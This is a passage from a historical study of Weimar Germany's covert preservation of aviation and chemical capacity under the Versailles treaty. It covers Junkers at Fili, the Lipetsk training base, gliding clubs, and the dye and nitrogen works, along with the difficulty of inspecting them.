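Byers traces the trouble largely to money. In December 1921 the Reichswehr's representatives, led by Major Oskar von Niedermayer, set aside 150 million paper marks for the first stage, refitting a disused car works. Junkers's staff calculated that it would take another 350 million. Because Niedermayer also signed their February 1922 agreement with the Soviet government, they assumed that the Reichswehr had accepted their estimate. They did not know that he had added a secret annex with the lower figure. In March the Reichswehr told them they would get only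 140 million.

Inflation then destroyed much of that sum's value. The first 40 million marks the Reichswehr paid, in March 1922, were worth about $118,000. The 35 million it paid in July were worth about $66,000.

Junkers went ahead anyway. His contract of November 1922 required a plant that could make 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year, but the Soviet government promised to buy only a fifth of the aircraft. In January 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr and blocked trade with the rest of Germany, which cut Junkers off from his duralumin supplier. To save time he built aircraft at Dessau and had them reassembled at Fili, which the Soviet side called a breach of contract. By December 1924 the Soviet government had received 73 of the 100 aircraft in its first order, and none performed as the contract required.

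The Reichswehr was also a poor customer. When it needed fighters during the Ruhr crisis, it bought them from Fokker in the Netherlands, whose aircraft were much better. In March 1924 Junkers's negotiator, Gotthard Sachsenberg, warned the Reichswehr of a $3.3 million budget shortfall. The 1926 settlement that returned Junkers's German factories to him also ended the Fili venture.

At Fili, the host government wanted warplanes, and there was no control commission to stop Junkers from making them. He still could not build a working industry there because he lacked capital and steady orders. Most German aircraft makers had the same problem until 1933.

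### Research on trams and windmills

Research needed far less money than a factory. The Aerodynamics Research Institute in Göttingen, founded in 1907, had a wind tunnel, where engineers blow air past a model and measure the forces on it. DLRmagazine's *From the car to the tram brake* describes aviation research as banned until 1922. The treaty's air clauses do not mention research, but a ban on building aircraft took away most of the institute's customers.

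The institute looked for customers outside aviation. In 1921 the former aircraft designer Edmund Rumpler had it test a streamlined car, and Daimler sent models of racing cars. It studied drag on locomotives, brakes for Berlin trams and, for the Swiss Ski Federation, the best posture for a ski jumper. The vacuum cleaner industry paid it to measure how easily air passed through dust bags. Even after the Allies eased the restrictions in 1925, the institute still depended heavily on this work.

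Some of these contracts did little more than pay salaries. Others advanced the science of flight, and the best example is the work on wind turbines by Albert Betz, the deputy director. Much the same theory covers aircraft propellers and wind turbines, because both are sets of rotating wings. A propeller uses engine power to push air backwards, while a turbine takes power out of moving air. Betz had worked on propellers before and during the war, and in 1926 he published a theory of turbine blades that engineers still use.

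*Between World War I, the Treaty of Versailles and rearmament* (Kamp, 2026) is a history of the institute presented by its successor, the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Kamp finds that militarily relevant research continued indirectly through civil aviation, work for industry, and studies of vehicles and wind energy. Kamp concludes that the institute both preserved and advanced aerodynamic knowledge in these years, and attributes this to the continuity of its organisation and staff.

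This kind of latent military capacity was almost impossible to ban. An inspector who watched a tram brake being tested would have seen only civilian work. To stop the researchers from learning anything useful for warplanes, the Allies would have had to close the wind tunnel and keep its staff out of related work.

### Which aircraft did designers intend for war?

There is only weak evidence that the German airliners of the 1920s could be quickly and secretly converted to military use. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes German civil aircraft of this period as "dual-use" machines that the government could convert in this way, but Junkers designed the F 13 to carry passengers and sold it around the world. Budrass finds that the 1922 definitions, while in force, kept German airlines' aircraft unfit for military service. The G 24 had a bomber version, but it was adapted from the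 airliner, and an air force would have wanted to adapt any large, reliable aircraft of the time.

The evidence of military intent is much stronger for a small group of aircraft from about 1930 onwards. Heinkel built the He 45 and He 46 for reconnaissance, and Arado built the Ar 65 as a fighter. Dornier designed its twin-engined Do F of 1932 as a bomber but presented it as a freight carrier, and it entered service as the Do 11.

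The best-known cases of disguise came later still. According to Weapons and Warfare, Heinkel designed the He 111 as a bomber from the outset, although the public first heard about a civil version. The same site says that Dornier built the Do 17 in 1934 as a fast mailplane for Lufthansa, which found it uneconomic, and that an air ministry official then had it redesigned as a bomber. The Do 17 may in fact have been meant as a bomber from the start, since a six-seat aircraft with a very thin fuselage was never likely to earn much money. But both aircraft appeared after Hitler had begun to build an air force, so they are poor evidence of what Luft Hansa was for in 1926.

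### The industry at the end of 1932

No single source gives a complete inventory for that December, but figures from nearby dates show the scale:

| Asset | Condition |
|---|---|
| Workers | 3,500 to 4,000 in 1933 |
| Output | About 31 aircraft of all types a month in 1933 |
| Airline | 162 aircraft in 1926; about 300 pilots in 1928 |
| Transport aircraft in production | Ju 52 and the smaller Junkers W 33 and W 34 |
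| Military aircraft already flying | He 45, He 46, Ar 65 and Do F |
| Missing | Powerful modern engines, large factories, trained production workers, and squadrons ready to fight |

Weapons and Warfare's *Dornier Do.19* gives the lower figure for workers and the figure for output. These imply one aircraft a year for every nine or ten workers, so many of the aircraft must have been small. The history website HistClo reports that aircraft firms received 84 million Reichsmarks for civilian projects from 1927 to 1931, or about 17 million a year. That is close to Luft Hansa's annual subsidy, and the two sums may overlap.

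Some writers see this industry as a reserve that Germany deliberately built up. The article on the Do 19 credits the foresight of planners in the defence ministry, the airline and the firms. The RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe* groups the subsidies of the 1920s with secret training and warplanes disguised as civilian aircraft. Byers writes that the transport ministry and the Reichswehr both used Luft Hansa to rearm covertly.

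Budrass agrees that the airline had tasks in secret rearmament, but says the military had much less control over civil aviation. In May 1919 Helmuth Wilberg, who became the Reichswehr's chief air planner, judged that Germany could not improvise an air force in a crisis simply by putting civil aviation under military command. His office at first consisted of himself, a sergeant and an administrator. Late in 1919 he proposed state-run transport squadrons that the army could call on. August Euler, the head of the civil aviation office, distrusted military flyers and refused, and Wilberg ended the meeting by asking whom the army should contact to charter an aircraft.

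The navy set up a disguised air company, Severa, which ran coastal airfields and towed targets for anti-aircraft gunners. It was one of a group of secret naval businesses that included a film company and a bacon factory. The film company went bankrupt in 1927, the press exposed the scheme, and the head of the navy and the defence minister had to resign.

Politicians from the Social Democrats to the far right also supported civil aviation, largely independently of the Reichswehr, because they saw flying as a way to restore Germany's standing after the defeat. Budrass argues that this enthusiasm brought in money the army could hardly have obtained for itself, since much of the public distrusted the military.

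The evidence fits a deliberate policy with a limited aim. The subsidy rules show that the government meant to preserve an aircraft industry, and Brandenburg justified the airline to the Reichswehr on those grounds. The policy helped mainly with design. In 1933 Germany had engineers who could develop a modern airframe, but very little capacity to build such aircraft in quantity.

By 1932 the Reichswehr's leaders were tired of seeing money they regarded as theirs go to an airline, while disarmament talks in Geneva brought a legal air force no closer. Budrass reports in junge Welt that by early 1933 officials had signed papers to militarise Luft Hansa openly. Hitler's appointment as chancellor stopped the plan, because he needed the airline as a civilian cover.

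## How were airmen trained without an air force?

By 1932 Luft Hansa's pilots could cross Germany at night, but the airline did not teach them to aim a gun, direct artillery fire or fight in formation. In the 1920s Germans could attend a commercial flying school or take up gliding. The Reichswehr sent about two hundred men on to a secret base in the Soviet Union, where they could train in warplanes. A small air staff hidden in the army chose these men and found the money.

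### The air staff inside the army

In May 1920 General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, ordered the last of Germany's flying units to disband. Helmuth Wilberg, who drafted the order, ended it with a promise that the air arm's spirit lived on. According to *Volk, flieg du wieder!* (Bietau, 2023), a history of flying on the Wasserkuppe mountain, about 120 former flying officers stayed in the Reichswehr, roughly 3 per cent of the 4,000 officers the treaty allowed.

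Each division had two such officers, who helped the others learn to plan for an air force they did not have. A captain lectured on foreign air forces and, during war games and manoeuvres, told commanders what each side's aircraft would have done. A lieutenant ran a photographic office that produced the teaching material.

In Berlin, a disguised air inspectorate worked within the Truppenamt, the office that had taken over the abolished General Staff's work. Much of what historians know about it comes from Helm Speidel, an officer who worked on its secret programme from 1927 to 1933. Speidel wrote *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) from memory because the Reichswehr had routinely destroyed most of the papers. He describes a long-term plan for fighter, reconnaissance and courier units, and calls it purely defensive. This somewhat understates the plan's offensive potential, since he also says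 that the long-range reconnaissance aircraft could serve as light bombers.

Speidel puts the inspectorate's budget at about 10 million marks a year in the decade before 1933, compared with Luft Hansa's subsidy of 18 million. About 5 million went on training and other work in Germany, 3 million on developing, testing and buying equipment, and 2 million on the main Soviet base. The defence ministry hid the money from the full parliament, but cabinet members and a few trusted party representatives, including a Social Democrat, knew.

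Serving inside the army also affected the airmen's ideas about air war. *Airpower in 20th Century* notes that the Luftwaffe's senior officers all came from the army and were at first reluctant to wage an air war independently of it. Supporting ground forces therefore became central to their thinking.

### The commercial pilot school

At first the Reichswehr used Sportflug, a nominally private company with ten flying schools across Germany. The Paris agreement of 1926 stopped the state from funding these schools, and half of them closed. A commercial pilot school, the Deutsche Verkehrsfliegerschule (DVS), had opened at Staaken, near Berlin, in 1925 to train pilots for the airlines. It added a branch at Schleissheim, near Munich, in 1927. In 1929 it moved from Staaken to Braunschweig, partly for more room and partly to hide its military work better. Naval flyers trained on the coast.

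Future airline pilots learned there alongside young men just out of school whom the Reichswehr had chosen as officer candidates, under the cover name *Jungmärker*. In about 1927 the head of the army approved an intake of 30 a year. The candidates learned to fly before they enlisted, which got around two limits because they did not yet count as members of the Reichswehr. The treaty capped the number of officers, and Bietau reports that the Paris agreement allowed only 72 members of the Reichswehr to fly, and then only as private sportsmen.

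Serving officers, known as *Altmärker*, kept in practice at two other civilian schools, at Würzburg and Böblingen, by flying at least 15 to 20 hours a year, including aerobatics, night flights and cross-country flights. Robert Ritter von Greim, a wartime fighter pilot, ran the Würzburg school from 1927. His students there included Elly Beinhorn, who became one of Germany's best-known sports flyers. In 1934 he took command of the Luftwaffe's first fighter wing.

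All the Reichswehr's pilots followed the same course up to a civil licence called the B2. Until then they needed the same skills as an airline pilot, so a visitor watching them fly could not have picked out the future officers. Speidel recalls that secrecy became harder to keep mainly because the number of pupils grew every year.

The schools could train pupils only until they needed to move on to warplanes. Each year about 30 of the Schleissheim pupils stayed on to train as fighter or reconnaissance pilots, and the ten best went to the Soviet Union.

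The Reichswehr also needed observers, who sat behind the pilot to navigate, take photographs, work the radio and direct artillery fire. They could learn the theory in Germany. In 1927 and 1928 they practised directing fire by setting up an aircraft radio more than 1,000 metres up a mountain, with a gun battery and its target on the plain below, and correcting the battery's fire from there. In 1929 their course joined the DVS at Braunschweig under the name of a night-flying department.

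### Lipetsk

In 1923 the Reichswehr ordered about 100 aircraft from Fokker, including 50 new D.XIII fighters, before it had anywhere to fly the fighters. It paid with money raised to resist the French occupation, but the resistance collapsed before the aircraft were ready, and Germany could not legally keep them.

The Soviet government first offered an airfield at Odessa, then one at Lipetsk, a town about 400 kilometres south-south-east of Moscow, after the German navy dropped out of the plan. The two sides signed an agreement in April 1925, and the D.XIIIs left by ship for Leningrad that June. Speidel remembered about 100 fighters at Lipetsk, but surviving lists show 50 to 60 D.XIIIs.

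The base passed as part of a Soviet air unit, and Soviet militia guarded it. The Reichswehr wanted to train specialists who could later form the core of an air force, to test weapons, and to work out tactics for new manuals. The Soviets wanted German expertise. By the end of 1926, 45 mechanics had completed technical courses there and 16 Soviet pilots had received fighter training.

The fighter course ran from May to September, after the pupils had learned basic flying in Germany. They first got used to a faster aircraft, then practised formation flying, shot at targets with camera guns and live ammunition, and fought mock battles. They worked up from single aircraft to squadrons of nine, and sometimes two squadrons fought each other.

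The training had serious gaps. The Fokkers wore out and the Reichswehr could not replace them. The planes also climbed poorly, and the base was short of oxygen equipment, so pilots got too little practice at high altitude. Partly for this reason, the instructors turned to low-level attack, and by the end of the 1920s they had fitted bomb racks to some of the fighters. The manuals dated from the end of the war, so the instructors had to develop new tactics while they taught.

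The Germans also learned how quickly trained pilots become less fit to fly fighters. From 1925 to 1927 Lipetsk gave refresher courses to wartime fighter pilots, but from 1928 it accepted only school-leavers for new fighter training, because older men coped less well with the strain. Groves's 24-hour estimate for the Gotha had depended on having trained men ready to fly.

Observers spent six months on theory in Germany and six months flying at Lipetsk. Their course ended at a Soviet training ground near Voronezh, where they directed artillery fire from the air and worked with Soviet troops. They practised bombing less than navigation, radio, photography and gunnery.

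Totals for the school depend on who is counted. Speidel gives about 120 fighter pilots from 1925 to 1933 and about 100 observers from 1928 to 1930. His 120 includes wartime pilots on refresher courses and the school's instructors, so fewer than 120 were new fighter pilots. Larger totals add more than 300 ground staff and about 450 administrators and instructors. Those 450 must have served at different times, because the permanent staff averaged about 60. Pupils and test crews brought the number of Germans living at the base to about 200 in summer, and to about 300 after 1930.

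At Speidel's figure of 2 million marks a year, Lipetsk cost 20 million to run over ten years, or about 90,000 marks for each pilot and observer. The full cost was higher, because this excludes the Fokkers and the original construction. The 2 million is best read as an average, since the school cost 3.9 million in 1929 and 3.1 million in 1930.

Part of the money supported weapons tests, which expanded from 1928. German engineers could test aerial cameras at home because survey firms bought them too. They had to test bombs, machine guns and bombsights at Lipetsk because these could not pass as civilian equipment. In 1931 the Reichswehr chose two standard models each for fighters, short-range reconnaissance aircraft and long-range reconnaissance aircraft. It did not build them in quantity because they would soon have been out of date, but it had plans for series production ready when Hitler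 took power.

The *Jungmärker* courses, the observer courses and the large-scale tests at Lipetsk all began in 1928, the year after the last Allied inspectors left Germany. The Reichswehr had planned some of this earlier, but selecting and preparing so many men at home was probably easier once the inspectors had gone.

Speidel says the fighter pilots later needed only a very short conversion course before they could fight in modern aircraft. He was praising a programme he had helped to run, but these pilots had already practised the shooting and formation tactics that a newly trained civil pilot would have had to learn from scratch.

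### Gliding

Students from Darmstadt had flown gliders from the Wasserkuppe, a 950-metre mountain in central Germany, before the war. In March 1920 Oskar Ursinus, who edited the magazine *Flugsport*, published a Dresden flying club's call for a competition there. The first flight that summer lasted eight seconds, and the best, in a monoplane from the technical university at Aachen, lasted two minutes and 22 seconds. In 1922 Friedrich Hentzen stayed up for just over three hours.

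Pilots made this progress by learning to use rising air. A glider always sinks through the air around it, but it climbs when that air rises faster than the glider sinks. Wind rises when it meets a hillside, and the Deutsches Museum credits Arthur Martens with the first long flight on such air, in 1922. In 1928 pilots began to use thermals, columns of warm rising air, and no longer had to stay near a slope.

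Martens opened a school on the Wasserkuppe in 1923–24. In August 1924 gliding groups from the surrounding Rhön hills and from Rossitten, on the East Prussian coast, formed the Rhön-Rossitten Society. It took over Martens's unprofitable school, organised the yearly competitions, designed gliders and studied air currents.

The ban on building aircraft probably did more to start gliding than the 1922 definitions, which Bietau calls the sport's "father", at least as a metaphor. The first two competitions took place before the definitions existed. But gliding continued to spread after 1926, when Germans could build and fly powered civil aircraft freely, so its low cost must explain part of its appeal.

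Gliding was good training for designers. Because gliders had no engine, designers had to reduce drag and weight, and they learned the advantages of long, narrow wings. In university groups at Darmstadt, Aachen and elsewhere, engineering students could build an aircraft and then see how it flew. Theodore von Kármán, who worked with the Aachen group, later called the Allies short-sighted for encouraging the expertise they had hoped to suppress.

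Some of these designers later built warplanes. Willy Messerschmitt ran a gliding school on the Wasserkuppe in 1922 and 1923. Alexander Lippisch, the Rhön-Rossitten Society's chief designer, later worked on Messerschmitt's Me 163 rocket fighter. But the aircraft firms' design offices had built advanced metal airliners before they could have learned much from gliding.

### Were the gliding clubs a disguised air force?

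The idea that gliding clubs secretly trained the Luftwaffe is old. Wonders of World Aviation, a popular British work from about 1938, reported that gliding had "greatly aided" the supply of pilots. A caption in Air Force Magazine (2014) says that the pilots of a squadron Hitler inspected in 1935 had trained in civilian flying clubs, but it does not specify gliding.

The Reichswehr took an interest in gliding. Captain Kurt Student, a wartime fighter pilot who later commanded Germany's paratroops, helped run the 1921 competition and crashed in it. He organised early gliding lessons for officers and other soldiers from nearby Fulda, and Seeckt visited the mountain that autumn. By early 1923 Student and Wilberg sat on the training committee of a new gliding company. Student was also helping to develop military aircraft, and he later helped set up Lipetsk.

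Bietau draws part of the account of Student's motives from a 1942 biography of the glider designer Gottlob Espenlaub, which Bietau warns is coloured by Nazi propaganda. The biographer had good reason to present a popular sport as early preparation for the Luftwaffe. The names on the training committee are firmer evidence, because *Flugsport* printed them at the time.

The training itself is the best argument against the claim. Pupils took three tests:

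| Certificate | Flying required |
|---|---|
| A | One straight flight of 30 seconds |
| B | Five flights with turns, one minute each |
| C | One flight of at least five minutes, staying above the height of the launch |

A pupil could pass all three gliding tests, A, B and C, with less than eleven minutes in the air, not counting practice, whereas a serving officer on a refresher course flew at least 15 hours a year. In 1927 the Wasserkuppe pilots passed 91 A tests, 95 B tests and only 17 C tests.

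Gliding taught balance, smooth control, judgement in landing and a feel for the weather. A boy who had done it could probably learn to fly a powered aircraft faster, and an instructor could see early whether he had any talent. But gliding did not teach him to manage an engine, fly at high speed, keep formation, use a radio or shoot. A boy who had passed the C test was therefore a promising recruit, but not much closer to being a fighter pilot.

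Gliding was also unusually open for a secret military programme. Several hundred German women glided between the wars, and the early courses on the Wasserkuppe took pupils from America and Scandinavia. In describing how the Reichswehr found and trained its airmen in Germany, Speidel names the powered flying schools but does not mention gliding clubs.

Gliding probably mattered more for public enthusiasm. In August 1923 about 30,000 people came to the Wasserkuppe for the unveiling of a memorial to flyers killed in the war, whose inscription urged the German people to fly again. *Eyes Turned Skyward* (Haylon, 2018), an undergraduate thesis on aviation and German society, describes gliding as a middle-class pursuit that helped to restore national pride after the defeat. Many of the flyers also shared the Nazis' politics before the party took power. In the election of July 1932 the Nazis won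 more than half the votes cast on the mountain, compared with 37 per cent nationally.

In March 1933 the new government created the German Air Sports Association and put Bruno Loerzer, a wartime comrade of the air minister Hermann Göring, in charge. The association took over the flying clubs, along with their aircraft, money and members. It absorbed the Rhön-Rossitten Society on 1 June, and Bietau finds no public protest from the leading Wasserkuppe flyers.

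After that, the state did use gliding to prepare boys for the Luftwaffe. The British claim of 1938 is therefore fairly plausible for its own date, but it does not describe the clubs well as they were before 1933. The clubs had attracted some military sponsors and many nationalists, and they gave the government a ready-made organisation for finding recruits.

### Airmen available in January 1933

A rough count is possible from the figures for each group:

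| Group | Estimate | How the estimate is made | Main gap in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | 100–110 | Speidel's 120, less the 1933 course | High-altitude combat |
| Observers | 100–160 | Speidel's 100, plus up to 60 from Braunschweig in 1931 and 1932 | Bombing; for the later courses, work from real warplanes |
| Reconnaissance pilots | About 100 | 30 *Jungmärker* a year for five years, less the ten a year sent to Lipetsk | Experience in warplanes |
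| Luft Hansa pilots | About 300 | The 1928 total | All combat skills |

This gives roughly 300 to 370 airmen with some military training, or between 600 and 700 if the airline's pilots are included. The figure for reconnaissance pilots is the least certain because it assumes the schools filled every place and every pupil finished. The count also includes some men who were too old for combat or had left flying, but omits other civil pilots and the officers who only took refresher courses. It leaves out glider pilots because they would still have had to learn powered flight.

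Germany had no body of trained bomber crews. Luft Hansa's pilots came closest, but they had never practised bombing. The fighter pilots from Lipetsk could have filled about eleven squadrons of nine aircraft, with nobody left to replace losses or teach. They were more useful as instructors and squadron leaders, as the Reichswehr had planned. Foch had foreseen much the same role for the army's long-serving professionals in 1919.

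## Why were the dye and nitrogen plants left standing?

To rearm, Germany would need explosives as well as airmen, and in 1919 it still had the chemical works that had supplied its explosives. Most of these works stood on or near the Rhine, in territory that Allied troops had occupied since December 1918, so the Allies could have demolished them without any new fighting. Instead they inspected the works, took some of the dyes, copied some of the processes and let the works keep running.

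### How a dye works could serve a war

Dyes, many medicines and high explosives start from coal tar. Chemists distil the tar into a few simple compounds, such as benzene and toluene, and alter these in stages to make the product they want. The compounds they make along the way, called intermediates, can often be turned into several products. The stages use common materials such as sulphuric acid, nitric acid and chlorine, and much of the equipment is interchangeable.

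The German dye firms had built their plants to take advantage of this. Victor LeFebure, a British gas officer who had surveyed the Rhine factories after the armistice, describes an official mission's visit to one works in *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1921). The mission asked to see where the works made a chemical used in dyes and photography. The guides took the visitors to a large building full of assorted equipment and explained that the firm avoided equipment that could make only one product.

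The firms had not prepared for war production, however. In August 1914 the leading companies refused the Prussian War Ministry's request to make explosives, because their buildings lacked the safety features that insurers required. They agreed only to supply nitrates to the explosives makers. They changed their minds after an export ban and the British blockade cut them off from most of their customers and left their equipment and chemists idle.

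Conversion then went quickly. According to LeFebure, Bayer's works at Leverkusen took six weeks to turn standard dye equipment into a plant making 250 tons of TNT a month. Poison gas production could start even sooner, since some of the gases were already commercial chemicals. Three of the main works made 37 tons of chlorine a day in 1914, and their output less than doubled during the war, to 63 tons in 1918. LeFebure says that many plants were making gas in bulk within forty days, and others within forty hours. The matching figures sound rhetorical, but the general claim that conversion was fast is believable.

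The army needed longer than the industry to prepare for gas warfare. Bretislav Friedrich and Jeremiah James recount in their chapter of *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017) that German commanders turned to chlorine in January 1915 and had gas troops at Ypres by February. Those troops called off seven attempts because of the wind before they attacked on 22 April. The time needed to field the weapon therefore depended more on training and weather than on chemistry.

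Countries without a large dye industry took much longer. The Germans first fired mustard gas, which blisters the skin, in July 1917. The Allies soon identified it, but the French could not use it themselves until June 1918, and British mass production began only that September. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed Germany's gas research, had warned in 1917 that Germany must win within a year, before the Allies could copy its new gases. He was about right, since the dye industry gave Germany a lead of eleven to fourteen months. But by the armistice the United States alone could make 900 tons of mustard gas a month, while Germany had made less than 8,000 tons in the whole war.

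Poison gas in a storage tank also needs further work before it can be used as a weapon. The German army had to build special depots to fill shells with mustard gas. These depots had no civilian use, so a control commission could close them without harming trade.

### From air to explosives

Making explosives requires nitric acid. Before 1914 German firms made it mainly from Chilean saltpetre, which the wartime blockade cut off. Germany replaced much of it with synthetic nitrogen. Haber had worked out the process in the laboratory, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had brought it to industrial scale in 1913 at Oppau, beside BASF's main works at Ludwigshafen.

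The process combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia. A separate plant then reacts the ammonia with oxygen and water to make nitric acid. In outline:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightarrow 2NH_3}$$

$$\mathrm{NH_3 + 2O_2 \rightarrow HNO_3 + H_2O}$$

Explosives makers use nitric acid to turn toluene into TNT and cellulose into propellant for guns. They can also combine it with more ammonia to make ammonium nitrate, which is both an explosive and a fertiliser. An inspector at the ammonia plant could learn how much nitrogen Germany was making, but not whether it would be used for fertiliser or munitions.

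The war greatly expanded this industry. Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, only 4,000 of them from Haber's process, according to figures LeFebure quotes from the German newspaper *Frankfurter Zeitung*. BASF then enlarged Oppau and in 1917 opened a second works at Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany. By October 1919 the newspaper put the capacity of the finished plants at 300,000 tons a year. Their wartime output was much lower, probably around 100,000 tons in 1918, because Leuna was still growing when the war ended.

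LeFebure believed that without the Haber-Bosch process Germany would have had to stop fighting after the summer of 1915, and Friedrich and James report that many histories of the war agree. The date is probably too early, because Oppau was still fairly small in 1915 and Germany also had saltpetre seized in Belgium and ammonia from coke ovens. The claim is much stronger for the later years of the war.

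### LeFebure's argument

LeFebure argued that disarming Germany meant little while it dominated dye making. He reasoned that a disarmed country could not keep large arsenals, so its next surprise weapon would have to come from an industry that did peaceful work until the last moment. Guns and tanks were unlikely to be that weapon because they need special factories, long trials and trained crews, all of which inspectors can find. A government needed only a trained chemist with ordinary laboratory equipment to develop a new gas, and an existing dye works to make it.

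LeFebure thought inspection could not solve the problem. A chemist at the next bench might not know that a colleague was looking for a weapon, and ordinary research had discovered several war gases decades before anyone used them in battle. Production was also hard to monitor. Leverkusen had twenty huge blocks, and a single block might be making a hundred compounds at once, many of them inside closed vessels. Most of the stages in making a war gas could look like ordinary dye work, and a government could wait until war began to start production. He wrote that catching a violation would require many inspectors who knew the processes as well as the plant's own staff. He was too pessimistic in the long run, since the chemical weapons treaty of 1993 sent inspectors into civilian plants, but nobody in 1921 had a workable scheme.

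LeFebure was less persuasive on explosives, where his figures make the threat look larger than it was. The treaty let Germany keep about half a million shells. He calculated that the dye firms, which had made over 2,000 tons of explosives a week during the war, could fill all of them in less than two days. But they would then have run out of shells, because the treaty also closed most of the factories that made shells and guns.

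He replied that gas was different because an army could fire it from simple steel tubes that any tube works could make. In his preface to the book, Marshal Foch added that aircraft could carry more weight every year and could drop gas on armies and on cities far behind them. If Foch was right, German airliners and dye works were more dangerous together than separately.

LeFebure concluded that the Allies should use Articles 168 and 169 of the treaty, which covered arms factories and surplus military plant, to destroy the chemical works that Germany had built for war and did not need in peacetime. He also concluded that they should build up their own dye industries so that no country had a monopoly.

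### The case for leaving them alone

The London weekly The Spectator, in *The Riddle of the Rhine* (1921), a review of the book, liked the second idea but thought the first absurd. It argued that if the Allies destroyed chemical works because they might one day make gas, they ought to destroy German steel works too, since those might make guns to shell London. It also pointed out that Germany had not won the war with gas even with the advantage of surprise.

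LeFebure had already answered the point about steel by arguing that inspectors could see a steel works being converted to make guns but could not see a dye works being converted to make gas. He did not claim that chemicals were more useful in war than steel. The point about surprise is harder to answer, because Germany's lead in mustard gas had lasted about a year without deciding the war, and the Allies were now watching for the next new gas.

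Food was a stronger reason to spare the nitrogen plants. German soil was exhausted after years without enough fertiliser, and LeFebure conceded that this argument was strong. He still wanted Germany to prove that its farmers needed each plant, and he noted that total capacity from all sources, over 400,000 tons, was nearly twice what the country had used in 1913. But by the end of the 1920s German farmers were using roughly twice as much nitrogen as before the war. An Allied commission that destroyed the "surplus" in 1920 would have removed plants whose fertiliser farmers soon wanted.

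The Allies also wanted German goods. In 1913 Britain made only about a seventh of the dyes it used, and during the war a dye shortage threatened its textile mills. Destroying the plants would also have made it harder for Germany to pay reparations, because chemicals were among the few things it could export in quantity.

The German firms objected that inspectors would steal their trade secrets, which was a convenient excuse but also a reasonable fear. Hardly anyone understood a modern dye works well enough to inspect it except people who worked for rival firms or might soon do so. LeFebure, for example, had surveyed the Rhine factories as an Allied officer, and by October 1920, according to his preface, he was associated with the dye industry himself. His American publisher, the Chemical Foundation, owned thousands of patents seized from German firms. Both he and his publisher stood to gain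 from his remedy, though that doesn't refute his argument about inspection.

### What the Allies did instead

At first the Allied occupation protected the works. During the German revolution of November 1918, angry employees threatened managers along the Rhine, and one director is said to have escaped by river at night. He came back when the British army arrived. LeFebure repeats rumours that some directors had been ready to sell their works to the Allies before the troops restored order.

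Inspection began slowly. The main British mission, under the chemist Harold Hartley, toured the factories in January and February 1919. Hartley concluded that every chemical factory was now a "potential arsenal". The staff at Oppau were polite but sullen. They allowed a US Navy lieutenant named McConnel a quick look round, but on his third day threatened to complain to the Peace Conference if he stayed. LeFebure blamed the Allies for giving their inspectors so little support and for accepting too readily that Oppau was mainly a fertiliser works.

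An accident in September 1921 showed how little outsiders knew about Oppau. A store of fertiliser there exploded and killed more than 500 people. The fertiliser contained ammonium nitrate, which was enough to explain the explosion, but The Spectator reported in December that some people suspected the directors of hiding high explosives. BASF had the works making ammonia again within months.

The Allies had more success in acquiring German knowledge, though written knowledge was of limited use. Article 172 required Germany to describe its wartime processes. The American government had also seized about 4,500 German chemical patents during the war, which the Chemical Foundation bought for $250,000 in 1919. But a patent describes what reaction to use and seldom how to run it well on a large scale. The American firm DuPont had access to the patents but still hired chemists away from Bayer.

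Taking dyes as reparations worked badly. The treaty let the Allies claim up to half of Germany's existing stocks and, until 1925, a quarter of its new production. According to Invention & Technology, American textile makers liked the idea, but American chemical firms did not want the competition. The chemist Charles Herty went to Germany to see what was available and found mostly simple dyes that American companies could already make. Other Allied governments sold their shares on the world market and created a glut. Free or cheap German dyes also hurt the rival industries that the Allies were trying to build. In 1922 the United States gave up the rest of its claim.

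Those industries grew anyway, with help from tariffs and, in Britain, a ten-year ban on importing dyes without a licence. LeFebure's figures show how far they had come by the end of the war:

| Country | Dyes made in 1913 (tons) | Dyes used in 1913 (tons) | Dyes made in 1918 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 135,000 | 20,000 | 135,000 or more |
| Switzerland | 10,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| France | 7,500 | 9,430 | 18,000 |
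| United Kingdom | 4,500 | 31,730 | 25,000 |
| United States | 3,000 | 26,020 | 27,000 |
| Others | 3,000 | 72,820 | 4,000 |

The German figure for 1918 must be closer to capacity than to output, since the war had closed most of the country's export markets. Even so, Germany's share fell from 83 per cent to about 61 per cent. The United States could now make as much dye as it had used before the war, though not yet all the complicated types.

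France made a separate bargain over nitrogen. Oppau and Ludwigshafen lay in the French zone of occupation, and the French could have shut them. Bosch had gone to Versailles as an expert with the German peace delegation. In November 1919 BASF agreed to give the French government its ammonia process and to help it build a works that could make 100 tons of ammonia a day. In return, France stopped pressing for the destruction of the German plants. The planned works would supply about 30,000 tons of nitrogen a year, a tenth of the capacity BASF already had. It was 1924 before the French parliament set up the state company to run the works at Toulouse.

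The French deal probably did more to save Oppau than any general argument about fertiliser, because France was the power best placed to destroy the plant. The deal also made military sense for France, which would still have depended on imported nitrates for its explosives if it had demolished Oppau. Copying the process gave it a supply that an enemy fleet could not cut off.

This was LeFebure's second remedy in practice. Spreading the industry ended one country's monopoly by giving more countries the means to make gas and explosives, a drawback he did not dwell on. According to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, several European states between the wars thought it more dangerous for one side to have a near-monopoly of chemical weapons than for many states to have them, and they sold the technology abroad. The share of independent states with an active chemical weapons programme reached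 its highest level ever on the eve of the Second World War.

*Frontline and Factory*, a comparative history of the chemical industry in the First World War, describes the post-war controls as the world's first attempt to monitor dual-use chemical technologies, and judges it unsuccessful in the end. That judgement seems fair for the large German works. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Community of Interests of Dye-making Corporations plc (IG Farben)* mentions some dismantling but finds that the industry's production facilities and organisation remained largely intact.

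### IG Farben before 1933

The dye firms had lost patents, foreign branches and customers, and after 1919 they mainly wanted to win back trade. They had cooperated in a loose association since 1916. On 2 December 1925 six of them, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, merged into IG Farben, by far the largest chemical company in Germany.

*A Troubled Chapter in German Industrial History*, published by the successor company BASF, gives two main reasons for the merger. The firms wanted to cut costs by combining production and sales, and Bosch, who became head of the new company, needed money to develop synthetic fuel. BASF has an interest in how people see its past, but these commercial motives fit what the company did. The old BASF accounted for 45 per cent of the merged group's sales in 1925 thanks to its fertiliser business, which is good evidence that the nitrogen plants had a real civilian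 purpose by then.

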